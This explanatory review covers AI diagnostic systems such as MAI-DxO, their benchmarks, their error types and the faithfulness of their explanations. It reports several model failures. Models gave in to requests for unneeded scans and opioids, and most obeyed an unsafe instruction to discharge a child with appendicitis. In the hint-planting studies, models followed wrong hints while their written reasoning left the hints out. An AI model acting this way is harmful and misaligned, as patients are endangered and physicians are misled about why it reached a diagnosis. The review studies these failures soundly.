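Measuring the orchestrator's contribution requires comparing MAI-DxO with the same model working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives figures for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that TechCrunch took from the study's data. Inc. Russia gives the same figures and adds results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The table lists these alongside the 2025 result for o3. Its last column shows the percentage by which each model's wrong diagnoses fell when it worked inside MAI-DxO.

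| Model, on the NEJM cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 42% |
| o3 (2025) | 78.6% | 81.9% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% | about 53% |

GPT-5 alone ordered about $8,400 worth of tests per case. The orchestrator cut that by about $3,000 and raised accuracy by about four points. The result for o3 was much the same, with a modest gain in accuracy and a large saving. These sums are the estimated prices of the patient's tests, though Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* mistakenly describes them as the cost of running the AI.

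Choosing a better model matters more than adding the panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 22 points from the orchestrator but still scored ten points below GPT-5 alone. In 2025, the average gain across all the models tested was 11 points, and weaker models gained the most. Nori and colleagues suggest that a weak model benefits from being required to keep a list of diseases and choose tests systematically, while a strong one benefits mostly from limits on its spending.

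GPT-5.5 is an exception to that pattern. It is newer than GPT-5 but did worse alone, then gained about 15 points with the panel at a slightly lower cost. GPT-5.5 may handle the short instructions badly on long, difficult cases, perhaps by settling on a diagnosis too soon. If so, better instructions could also have produced part of that gain. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that orchestration must become useless as models improve.

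The orchestrator made no clear difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5 did about as well without it, at a similar cost, and GPT-5.5 scored around 85% with or without it. Microsoft's explanation is that gains shrink as a model approaches the highest accuracy the cases allow. That would explain GPT-5.5's result only if the limit were near 85%, which is possible because a hospital record may not contain enough information to settle every diagnosis.

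Another explanation is that emergency patients more often have common diseases that the model recognises immediately. Its first diagnosis would then usually be right, and Dr. Challenger would have little to correct. This would fit the finding in earlier sections that physicians' deliberate checking is most useful when recognition fails. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

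The comparison also doesn't show which part of the orchestrator helps. In the 2025 study, the instructions for a model working alone told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention money. MAI-DxO's instructions have one role dedicated to avoiding expensive tests, so some of the saving might come just from telling the model that cost matters. A fairer comparison would add a sentence to the instructions for the model working alone, asking it to keep costs down. It would also compare the version with several panels to several separate runs of the same model, since repeated attempts can raise accuracy without any roles.

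IBTimes UK also reports Microsoft's estimate that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered. That estimate may not apply to the version that scored 83.2%. With GPT-5 and no special cost-saving measures, the panel's tests cost about $5,400 a case. This would be half the physicians' cost only if they ordered more than $10,000 of tests a case, and in 2025 they averaged $2,963. The estimate may come from a cheaper version of the system, mentioned by SMARTmania, that reached 81%.

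Microsoft tested the orchestrator with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and the two GPT-5 models scored highest. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, which were all out by the time it was published. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how accurate the newest models are on their own, and nobody has published how much the orchestrator would improve their accuracy.

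### A model that read the record

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, includes an experiment using the records of 76 patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated. The model could not choose any tests for these patients.

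The researchers scored the model's diagnoses at three points between each patient's arrival and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Among 76 patients, the difference is about nine people, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

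The 67% is not directly comparable with MAI-DxO's 80.3%, even though both sets of patients came from the same hospital. Brodeur and colleagues counted diagnoses that were close to correct, used different patients and tested a much older model. MAI-DxO also had to request each finding, whereas o1-preview received what nurses and physicians had already written down.

Such a record reflects the staff's reasoning as well as the patient's findings. If it includes a blood test for lupus, an immune disease, a reader can infer that a physician already suspected lupus. The model's score therefore depends partly on how well the staff chose their questions and tests. A model could score well and still be poor at choosing what to ask or test. Gaps in the record can also mislead, because it doesn't show which questions nobody asked.

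On the other hand, Brodeur and colleagues used real patients' notes, with no results invented by software. The findings had the gaps and errors of emergency department records, which SDBench's Gatekeeper tends to remove. Their test is therefore more relevant to a program that offers a second opinion on an existing record, while SDBench comes closer to testing one that interviews patients or orders tests.

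In the study's other experiments, the model matched or outperformed both physicians and GPT-4. Nori and colleagues describe an earlier version from 2024, in which the model read NEJM cases and named the likely diseases and the best next test. It worked from a fixed summary, so the researchers could judge whether the test was sensible but not how the model would have interpreted the result.

### Were the physicians a fair comparison?

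The physicians in the SDBench studies were all generalists working alone. Of the 21 in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and four were general hospital physicians. In practice, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to a cancer specialist, who arranges the biopsy and makes the final diagnosis. In SDBench, the family doctor had to do all of this. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect one physician to master so many kinds of case.

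The missing specialists could make a large difference. In the 1982 evaluation of INTERNIST-I, which also used NEJM cases, the hospital clinicians and the expert discussants both did better than the program, although their scores aren't comparable with the ones here. Nobody has yet compared MAI-DxO with a hospital team on the same cases, and the 36.1% is almost no help in predicting how such a team would do.

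Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the first study for taking away the textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues that physicians normally use. Nori and colleagues had banned internet searches partly because physicians could have found the published cases online, and partly because some search engines now display AI-written answers. The 2026 study partly met the criticism by allowing reference materials, which raised the physicians' score by about 14 points. The criticism was therefore right, although references closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the AI system. If any physicians found the published cases while searching, their score of 36.1% is too high.

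Time may also have affected the physicians' scores. Those in the 2025 study completed an average of 36 cases each and spent 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them little reason to spend long on a difficult one. A real hospital team might spend days on one of these patients. Even so, the best of the 21 physicians scored only 41%, below GPT-4o working alone.

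The 2026 tests took place entirely in writing, which suits a language model better than a physician. Spider's Web notes that they involved no medical images, no patients who gave incomplete information and no follow-up over time. Through the text chat, physicians could not see how ill someone looked or wait a week to find out whether a symptom went away, as they normally can.

The comparison still has some value, because some patients can only see a lone generalist. Nori and colleagues mention remote clinics and health systems with few resources, where the realistic alternative to software may be one physician with a few reference books. The 2026 result is relevant there if the clinic can carry out the tests that the system requests, but it is much less relevant to a teaching hospital with specialists on site.

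### Nobody in the test was healthy

Every patient in the NEJM cases had a disease serious or unusual enough to publish. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO wrongly diagnoses a disease in such patients. The emergency cases provide little evidence on this, because all 325 patients were ill enough to be admitted.

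A system can score well on a benchmark of seriously ill patients and still wrongly diagnose serious disease in many people who do not have one. Suppose two systems each detect 90% of serious disease, but the first wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of people without a serious disease and the second does so in 30%. Both would score 90% on that benchmark. Now suppose that 1,000 people visit a clinic because they are tired, and ten of them have a serious disease.

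| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill people correctly diagnosed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other people wrongly diagnosed | about 50 of 990 | 297 of 990 |
| Chance that a serious diagnosis is right | 15% | 3% |

The second system would send nearly 300 people for treatment or further tests they did not need. SDBench penalises one kind of false diagnosis, since the Judge marks an answer wrong if it adds an unrelated disease to the correct one. But that rule applies only to patients who are already ill, so a system that never concluded that a patient was well would not be penalised.

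Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so rare diseases are far more common in SDBench than in a clinic. Nori and colleagues developed MAI-DxO's instructions using 248 of these cases, and instructions that work well on them might make a model too quick to suspect rare diseases in other patients. Testing on the 56 hidden cases can't reveal this problem, because they come from the same series.

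The cost figures have the same limitation. Spending several thousand dollars on tests is defensible for a hospital patient whose illness has baffled several physicians, but a tired, healthy person may need one cheap blood test or none. SDBench does not show whether MAI-DxO would order so few tests for that person.

Researchers outside Microsoft could now measure some of this, because Microsoft has published the benchmark's code. They would need a licence for the NEJM cases, and training and a data agreement for the hospital records. The emergency database is large, so it probably includes many patients who turned out to have nothing seriously wrong. Adding some of them to the benchmark would let researchers measure false alarms and unnecessary tests as well as correct diagnoses.

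## Where in the process do these systems make mistakes?

An accuracy score does not show which step of a diagnosis went wrong. A system may never consider the right disease, or may consider it but skip the test that would have confirmed it. The table lists the main possibilities for the man with chest pain, supposing he has a torn aorta.

| Step | Possible mistake | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
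| List the candidate diseases | Leaving out the right one | Nobody considers a torn aorta |
| Read the findings | Overlooking, misreading or inventing one | The program treats the uneven blood pressure as normal |
| Choose a question or test | Asking for something uninformative or unnecessary | It repeats the ECG instead of scanning the aorta |
| Weigh the result | Changing the diagnosis too much or too little | It blames the uneven pressure on the cuff |
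| Decide whether to stop | Stopping too early or too late | It diagnoses a heart attack before the scan, or keeps ordering tests while the aorta bleeds |

When strong language models made mistakes in studies from 2025 and 2026, they often misused a finding, did not ask for one, or gave a diagnosis before they had enough evidence. They seldom failed because they had never learned about the disease.

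### Missing diseases and misread findings

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in April 2026, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes and found them weakest at listing possible diseases (the differential diagnosis) and choosing tests. Every model failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, 2 Minute Medicine reports. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study.

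The 80% figure looks worse than it is because an answer failed unless it was fully correct. A list that included the right disease but left out an alternative could still fail. Medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The score therefore measures how closely a model reproduces a reference list, not how often it missed the right disease.

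*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, a 2025 study of patients with digestive symptoms, gives better evidence about why these systems make mistakes. The researchers sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models by cause. Lack of knowledge explained 32.3% of the errors by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early model, but only 4.2% of those by GPT-4o and none by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of GPT-4o's errors (72.9%) came from ignoring important clues, while most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (54.7%) came from misinterpreting them.

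Those models are now old, and the newest ones should have more medical knowledge, but small models can still lack the knowledge they need. In one case that Zeng and colleagues describe, Llama 3.1 8B obtained the patient's family history but still confused two inherited cholesterol disorders.

There is less evidence about invented findings. The 2025 study sorted errors into five causes, none of which was inventing a finding. Most of the tests in this section also supply findings as text, so they can't show how often a model would misread an X-ray or mishear a patient's answer.

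### Asking for too little and testing too much

Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared models that had to gather findings themselves with the same models given all the findings. They turned about a thousand published case reports into a simulated oral exam. A model questioned and examined the patient, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered tests and then gave a final diagnosis.

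Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the six models, was right 17% of the time before ordering tests, 35% afterwards, and 69% when it received all the findings at once. Grok 3 Mini had the largest gap, scoring 16% with the findings it had gathered and 60% with all of them. In one example, a model missed a heart attack because it skipped a targeted examination, while another model asked for the right findings and diagnosed it.

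The gap of 26 to 44 percentage points probably overstates the problem because the software, like SDBench's original Gatekeeper, returned "not available" to a sensible request for a scan that the case report did not include. But the gap is still too large to dismiss, and it shows that a model that can interpret findings may still fail to request them.

Models can also request too many tests. Chiu and colleagues saw this failure, and *GraphDx* reports that language models often test excessively when they have to reason about cost. In its program, a separate planner chooses the tests using a network of diseases and findings. Across three models, this cut test costs by 20–54% and raised the diagnostic success rate from 50–68% to 79–93%.

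Patients may also push a system into ordering a test. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency patients who pressed language models for care they did not need. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan and 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The researchers suggest that models resist less when the harm is delayed and uncertain. An unnecessary scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to worry and invasive procedures.

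Physicians overtest too. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary, so a model trained to imitate hospital records could also request too many. The evidence of harm from AI systems is still indirect. These studies counted tests, costs and simulated decisions, but did not follow patients who had an unnecessary scan because a program requested it.

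### The same findings in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which findings arrive should not affect the final probabilities. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether order affects language models. They split 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or make a final choice from ten listed diseases.

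Reordering the earlier findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this was general instability, because changing only the letters assigned to the ten diseases altered 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. Models also stopped at different points in the two sequences, so they had not always seen the same evidence when they answered. Feng and colleagues found that outcomes differed in 3.6% to 20.6% of the pairs in which the model had received all the necessary findings in both orders.

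The researchers also added misleading findings to 318 cases. In one, a man was losing his hearing because of a ball of fungus in his middle ear. The added finding was a pressure test suggesting fluid behind the eardrum, a much more common problem. A later tissue sample showed the fungus, so the added finding should not have changed the final diagnosis. Across the nine models, strongly misleading findings reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 percentage points compared with weakly misleading ones. They still had an effect when they came after the decisive evidence.

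Real patients often have old scars, minor abnormalities and more than one disease, so misleading findings are common. But physicians can ask follow-up questions about a suspicious result, which the models in this experiment could not do.

### Choosing an answer when none is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether five models would decline to answer when no option was correct. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections and removed the correct option from half of them. Although the instructions allowed the models to decline in such cases, they still chose an answer about 70% of the time on the altered questions.

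The researchers also used 861 health conversations and 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. For these, they counted a reply as premature closure if the model gave confident advice when it should have asked for more information, expressed doubt, directed the patient to urgent care or refused.

They then repeated each test with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, they told the model to decline to answer unless it was highly confident. For the other two tests, they told it to say when it lacked information and to recommend immediate care if the problem might be urgent. Each cell in the table gives the rate of premature closure without the safety prompt, then with it.

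| Model | Exam questions with no right option (MedQA) | Health conversations | Queries meant to provoke errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt helped every model, but all of them still failed on more than half of the provocative queries. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but became less accurate on the questions that had a right answer. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on these questions.

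The exam result is better evidence of how these systems take exams than of how they would care for patients. Choosing the least bad option is a good strategy in an ordinary exam, where one option is always right, but a real patient's case doesn't come with four options. The table supports this reading, because Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions but best on the provocative queries.

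In the conversations, which are more relevant, the models answered vague questions that did not sound dangerous without seeking more information 73% to 96% of the time. When a question was vague and possibly urgent, they responded with too little caution 5% to 36% of the time. The models seem to react better to signs of danger than to missing information. This is worrying for diagnosis because a serious disease can begin with vague, mild symptoms.

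Handler and colleagues define premature closure broadly, however. In one conversation, a patient mentioned that their hands were shaking. Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave some advice before recommending follow-up, without settling on a diagnosis or asking a question. In one of the provocative queries, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis and the user told the model to write notes sending the child home. Four of the five models made the mistake of obeying this unsafe instruction, some of them after naming appendicitis as the likely diagnosis.

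GPT-5.4, which had the lowest failure rate in the conversations, also judged the replies for the main results. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed, but both judges were among the models tested.

### Answering before the case is complete

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, studied the timing of answers more directly. Their benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 exam and teaching cases into pieces and reveals them one at a time. In one version, each of 11 models saw the question and answer options first, was told to wait until it had enough information to answer, and could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only after the last piece. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA.

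| Model | Whole case at once | First answer, question shown first | Final answer, question shown first | Question shown last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The models gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model with extra medical training, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and options, before receiving any information about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 3.7% of cases. When MedGemma-27B saw the question first, it left half of the MedQA cases unanswered, even after receiving every piece of the case.

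Strong models usually corrected their early mistakes when given the chance. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and did the reverse in only 1.7%. A system would benefit from this only if it let the model revise its diagnosis instead of ending the case at the first one. The benefit also disappears if someone acts on the first answer, for example by giving the man with chest pain a blood thinner.

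Fang and colleagues also changed when laboratory results appeared in 249 of the cases. When the results came on the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75.0% of the time, compared with 13.9% when they came on the fifth turn and 8.3% on the last. Part of this drop occurs because the model had probably answered many cases before the later results arrived. With early results, the model answered immediately in 88.0% of cases where laboratory tests are central to the diagnosis and in 45.5% of the others, such as skin and nerve diseases. Early answers did more damage in the second group, where blood tests are less likely to settle the diagnosis.

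The researchers suggest saving striking evidence until later. That is reasonable when software is summarising an old record, but it could be dangerous with a new patient. For example, nobody should withhold a blood test that points to a heart attack to keep the software from settling on a diagnosis too early.

### Knowing the disease and stopping anyway

Feng and colleagues marked the point in each case at which the findings first ruled out the other nine diseases. Three language models had to agree on this point. People with medical training checked a sample of 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurate, though they sometimes disagreed by a turn or so about the exact point.

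Models answered too early in between 15.8% of cases (Kimi K2.5) and 99.1% (Qwen3-8B, a small model). Larger and newer models generally answered early less often, but some of them often failed to answer at all. Turning on extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it replies, made early answers more common, and all seven models tested this way answered early in at least 94% of cases. This surprising result may depend on the particular instructions used, but it is a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes models less likely to answer early.

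The researchers then showed each model the findings it had missed in cases where it had stopped early with a wrong answer. Given the evidence up to the marked point, the models ranked the correct disease first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases. In the cases they now got right, the models had the knowledge to recognise the disease but had stopped before the decisive finding arrived.

In a second experiment, software blocked every answer before the marked point. For Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy on the 384 cases it had originally answered early rose from 47.1% to 82.8%. All nine models improved on the cases they had originally answered early, by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. This shows how much early stopping reduces accuracy, but the method can't be used with real patients because nobody can mark the right stopping point in advance.

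These results strongly support separating the decision about which disease is most likely from the decision about whether there is enough evidence to stop. A model with better medical knowledge will be better at identifying the likely disease, but may still misjudge whether it has enough evidence. In both MINT and Feng and colleagues' experiment, though, the next finding arrived automatically if the model waited. A real system must also choose which findings to request, and Chiu and colleagues' results suggest that this causes further errors.

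### Controlling when a model may answer

The simplest remedy is to delay asking for a diagnosis, which made most of the strong models in MINT nearly as accurate as they were when given the whole case. This is harder in practice, because a system needs a list of possible diseases to choose a test that distinguishes between them. It therefore cannot wait until all the tests are done to consider the diagnosis, but it can keep a provisional list and let another part of the program decide when to stop.

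Feng and colleagues built a program that works this way. It gives the model reference notes, taken from other case reports, on findings that distinguish similar diseases. When the model proposes a diagnosis, the program calls the same model again to check whether the evidence favours that disease over the alternatives and whether anything important is missing. Ordinary software then checks that the findings quoted in support appear in the patient's record. If a check fails, the program waits for more evidence. The table counts unanswered cases as wrong.

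| Model | Correct alone | Correct with checks | Unanswered alone | Unanswered with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 59.8% | 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 39.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 16.4% | 6.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 51 points with the checks, mostly because it answered more often. When it answered, it was right about 85% of the time alone and 93% with the checks. Its instructions said to wait until the evidence ruled out every other disease, and it may have followed them too strictly. The checks hardly changed how often it answered early (11.3% before and 10.9% after), but they reduced early answers from 50.2% to 14.9% for Qwen3.8-27B.

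In a test on 200 cases, removing the reference notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the second call lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0 points. So the improvement came from both added knowledge and better control over when to stop. With all components in place, the five models still failed to give a correct diagnosis in 15% to 37% of cases.

Other attempts, including the stopping check in EviDx, have had smaller effects. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric cases, models were less accurate when they answered early, and prompts encouraging them to wait before answering helped only a little.

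A system can also avoid wrong answers by hardly ever answering, which would make it useless. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) proposes a rule that guards against this by testing together the error rate among the cases a system decides by itself and whether it decides enough cases. A developer would still have to choose the acceptable error rate.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A stopping rule based on confidence works only if the confidence is reliable. In Chiu and colleagues' simulated exams, o4-mini's average stated confidence in its final diagnosis was 78%, but the diagnosis was exactly right 32% of the time. Near misses counted as wrong, so the true mismatch is smaller, though probably still substantial. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open model it tested on questions about medical images was overconfident, and that larger models were no better.

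Average calibration can also hide dangerous overconfidence on some types of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested one model on cases of memory loss and depression. In most conditions, the model was right every time and reported 75% to 85% confidence, so it was slightly underconfident. But when a patient had moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease along with conflicting evidence, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate why developers should check calibration separately on ambiguous cases, where it is most important for a system to keep investigating.

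Training in stages may reduce confident wrong answers. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a model trained this way to support its diagnosis with evidence and state how confident it was. Wrong answers given with high confidence made up 3.1% of its results, compared with 17.4% for a version trained in a single stage. About 18% of the high-confidence answers were still wrong, and the test used only 50 cases, with five runs of each.

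### Differences between patient groups

Researchers usually look for bias by changing a patient's sex, race or other characteristics while keeping the medical facts the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several such audits. The largest, FairMedQA, used 4,806 pairs of questions made from 801 vignettes and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between patient groups in 12 models.

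Some diseases are more common in one group, so a system can reasonably suggest different diagnoses for patients with the same symptoms. That difference can still lead to a bad decision. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models assessed patients with identical neurological symptoms. For young women, they tended to suggest idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects young women, and they rated the case as less urgent than a man's. The diagnosis was plausible, but the lower urgency was wrong because the condition can cause permanent loss of sight and needs prompt assessment.

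The largest gap in that study had an effect size above 2.2 on a scale that ends at about 3.1. A model would produce a gap of that size if, for example, it sent every man to the emergency department but only one in five women. The study found this gap for a particular set of symptoms, so it does not show how large the bias is across medicine.

The evidence on age is weaker. 2 Minute Medicine reports that the 21 models in the April 2026 study failed more questions about differential diagnosis and treatment when the patient was a young or middle-aged adult. The study used only 29 vignettes, so those patients may have had harder cases.

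Automated audits can also go wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that rewrote the opening of each case with a different sex and race. It kept the patient's age if the opening gave one and otherwise used 45, even for a newborn. In one failed check, a language model acting as judge flagged the suggestion of a brain tumour as a stereotype, first for a white man and then for a Black woman. Clinicians need to review such results before anyone treats them as evidence of bias.

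FairMedQA and the triage study both gave the models a fixed description of the patient, so they could not show whether a system that chooses its own questions and tests would investigate some patients less thoroughly than others.

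## Can the system's explanation be trusted as a record of its reasoning?

*Explanation as a Topic* reports a survey of 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But a plausible explanation is not always faithful, meaning that it doesn't always state what actually produced the answer. MYCIN, the rule-based program for infections, gave faithful explanations almost automatically. Language models give more readable explanations, but they may not be faithful.

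### MYCIN's answers to "why"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To find the organism behind an infection, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about organisms, checked each rule's conditions, and asked the user for anything it could not work out. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives an example of such a rule. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives some weight to *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria.

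The user could reply to any of MYCIN's questions by typing "why". In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The answer to the first "why" was that this would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The answer to the second was that this would help determine whether he had received corticosteroids, and the third brought up the rule about *E. coli*. Typing "how" instead traced a conclusion back to the rules behind it.

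MYCIN's explanations were a true record of its reasoning because it displayed the same rules that it ran. A faithful explanation can still describe bad reasoning, since MYCIN would have displayed a mistaken rule just as accurately.

William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and found that they learned little from the answers. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session in which a student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria* for a 34-year-old patient and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, although MYCIN had a rule linking the two. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion for GUIDON to use.

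MYCIN's explanations left out its diagnostic strategy because the strategy existed only in the order of the rules' conditions. The corticosteroid rule checks for meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial. This order sensibly moves from general to specific, but no rule stated that principle. Another rule checks that the patient is at least 17 before asking about alcoholism. The age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, yet MYCIN stored it in the same way as the medical evidence.

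The order of MYCIN's rules often had no medical meaning, because the program tried them in the order its developers had entered them. In one consultation, its questions covered brain surgery, crowded housing, alcohol, hospital-acquired infection and ear infection, in that order. A student who copied this sequence would learn to jump between hypotheses.

MYCIN also could not justify its rules. One rule forbade giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program contained only the prohibition.

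### How NEOMYCIN stated its strategy

Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical rules and wrote it as "metarules". When two diseases on the differential diagnosis differ in some feature of the disease process, one metarule has the program ask a question that separates them. This metarule is a general instruction for testing hypotheses, so it works for any such pair of diseases.

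*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a later version with 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine. When a user asked why the program had asked about a fever, it answered that it was trying to decide whether the patient had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it asked about recent hospital stays, it explained that it was completing the history with general questions. MYCIN could have given something like the first explanation, but not the second.

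NEOMYCIN built these answers from an "audit trail" that recorded, for each step, the task, the disease under test, the metarule that had started the task, and the questions and replies. The record had gaps wherever the developers had left a decision in ordinary program code, and they closed some of these gaps by rewriting two such functions as metarules. Hasling and colleagues also found that users had to understand the medical concepts before an explanation of strategy helped them much.

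### Why a language model's reasons are different

A transcript from MAI-DxO contains ranked diseases, a debate between five roles and a reason for each test, so it resembles NEOMYCIN's audit trail. But a language model has no list of rules to display. It writes explanations as it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. An explanation written after the diagnosis cannot have produced it, but reasoning written beforehand may have, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones. Even then, the first few findings may already have fixed the diagnosis, and the model may have written an argument to fit.

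Suppose the man with chest pain arrives with a referral letter that says "probable heart attack". A program diagnoses a heart attack and cites his sweating and his smoking. If it would have diagnosed a pulmonary embolism without the letter, its explanation omits the letter's effect on the diagnosis. The physician might then treat the diagnosis as an independent second opinion when the program has only repeated the one in the letter.

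Researchers look for such omissions by changing one thing and running the model again. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with general reasoning problems. In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the position of the correct answers followed a pattern. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned it.

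### Planting a wrong hint

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct medical version of this test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They gave three models 100 medical exam questions, first without a hint and then with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. They then checked whether the explanations mentioned the hint.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
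|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint clearly changed the answers, but two of the models almost always left it out of their explanations, which is strong evidence that those explanations were unfaithful. Claude mentioned the hint more often but still followed it when it was wrong as often as the others did, so disclosure did not make its answers safer. A reader would at least have known what to check.

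The test is harsher than most clinical situations, because a user who states that option B is correct may seem to be giving an instruction, whereas a referral letter only offers an opinion. Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the position test, and putting the correct answer to every example in second place had almost no effect on these newer models. Models may therefore ignore some irrelevant influences and follow others.

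Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out an influence makes an explanation unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation might omit one influence and still describe the others accurately. That is a fair point, but the accurate parts are of little use to a physician if the omitted influence decided the diagnosis.

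### Removing and changing the findings

A second kind of test starts from the reasons the model does give. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time.

In one question, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Its answer changed when researchers removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features. They concluded that the model's appeal to the facial features was a rationalisation.

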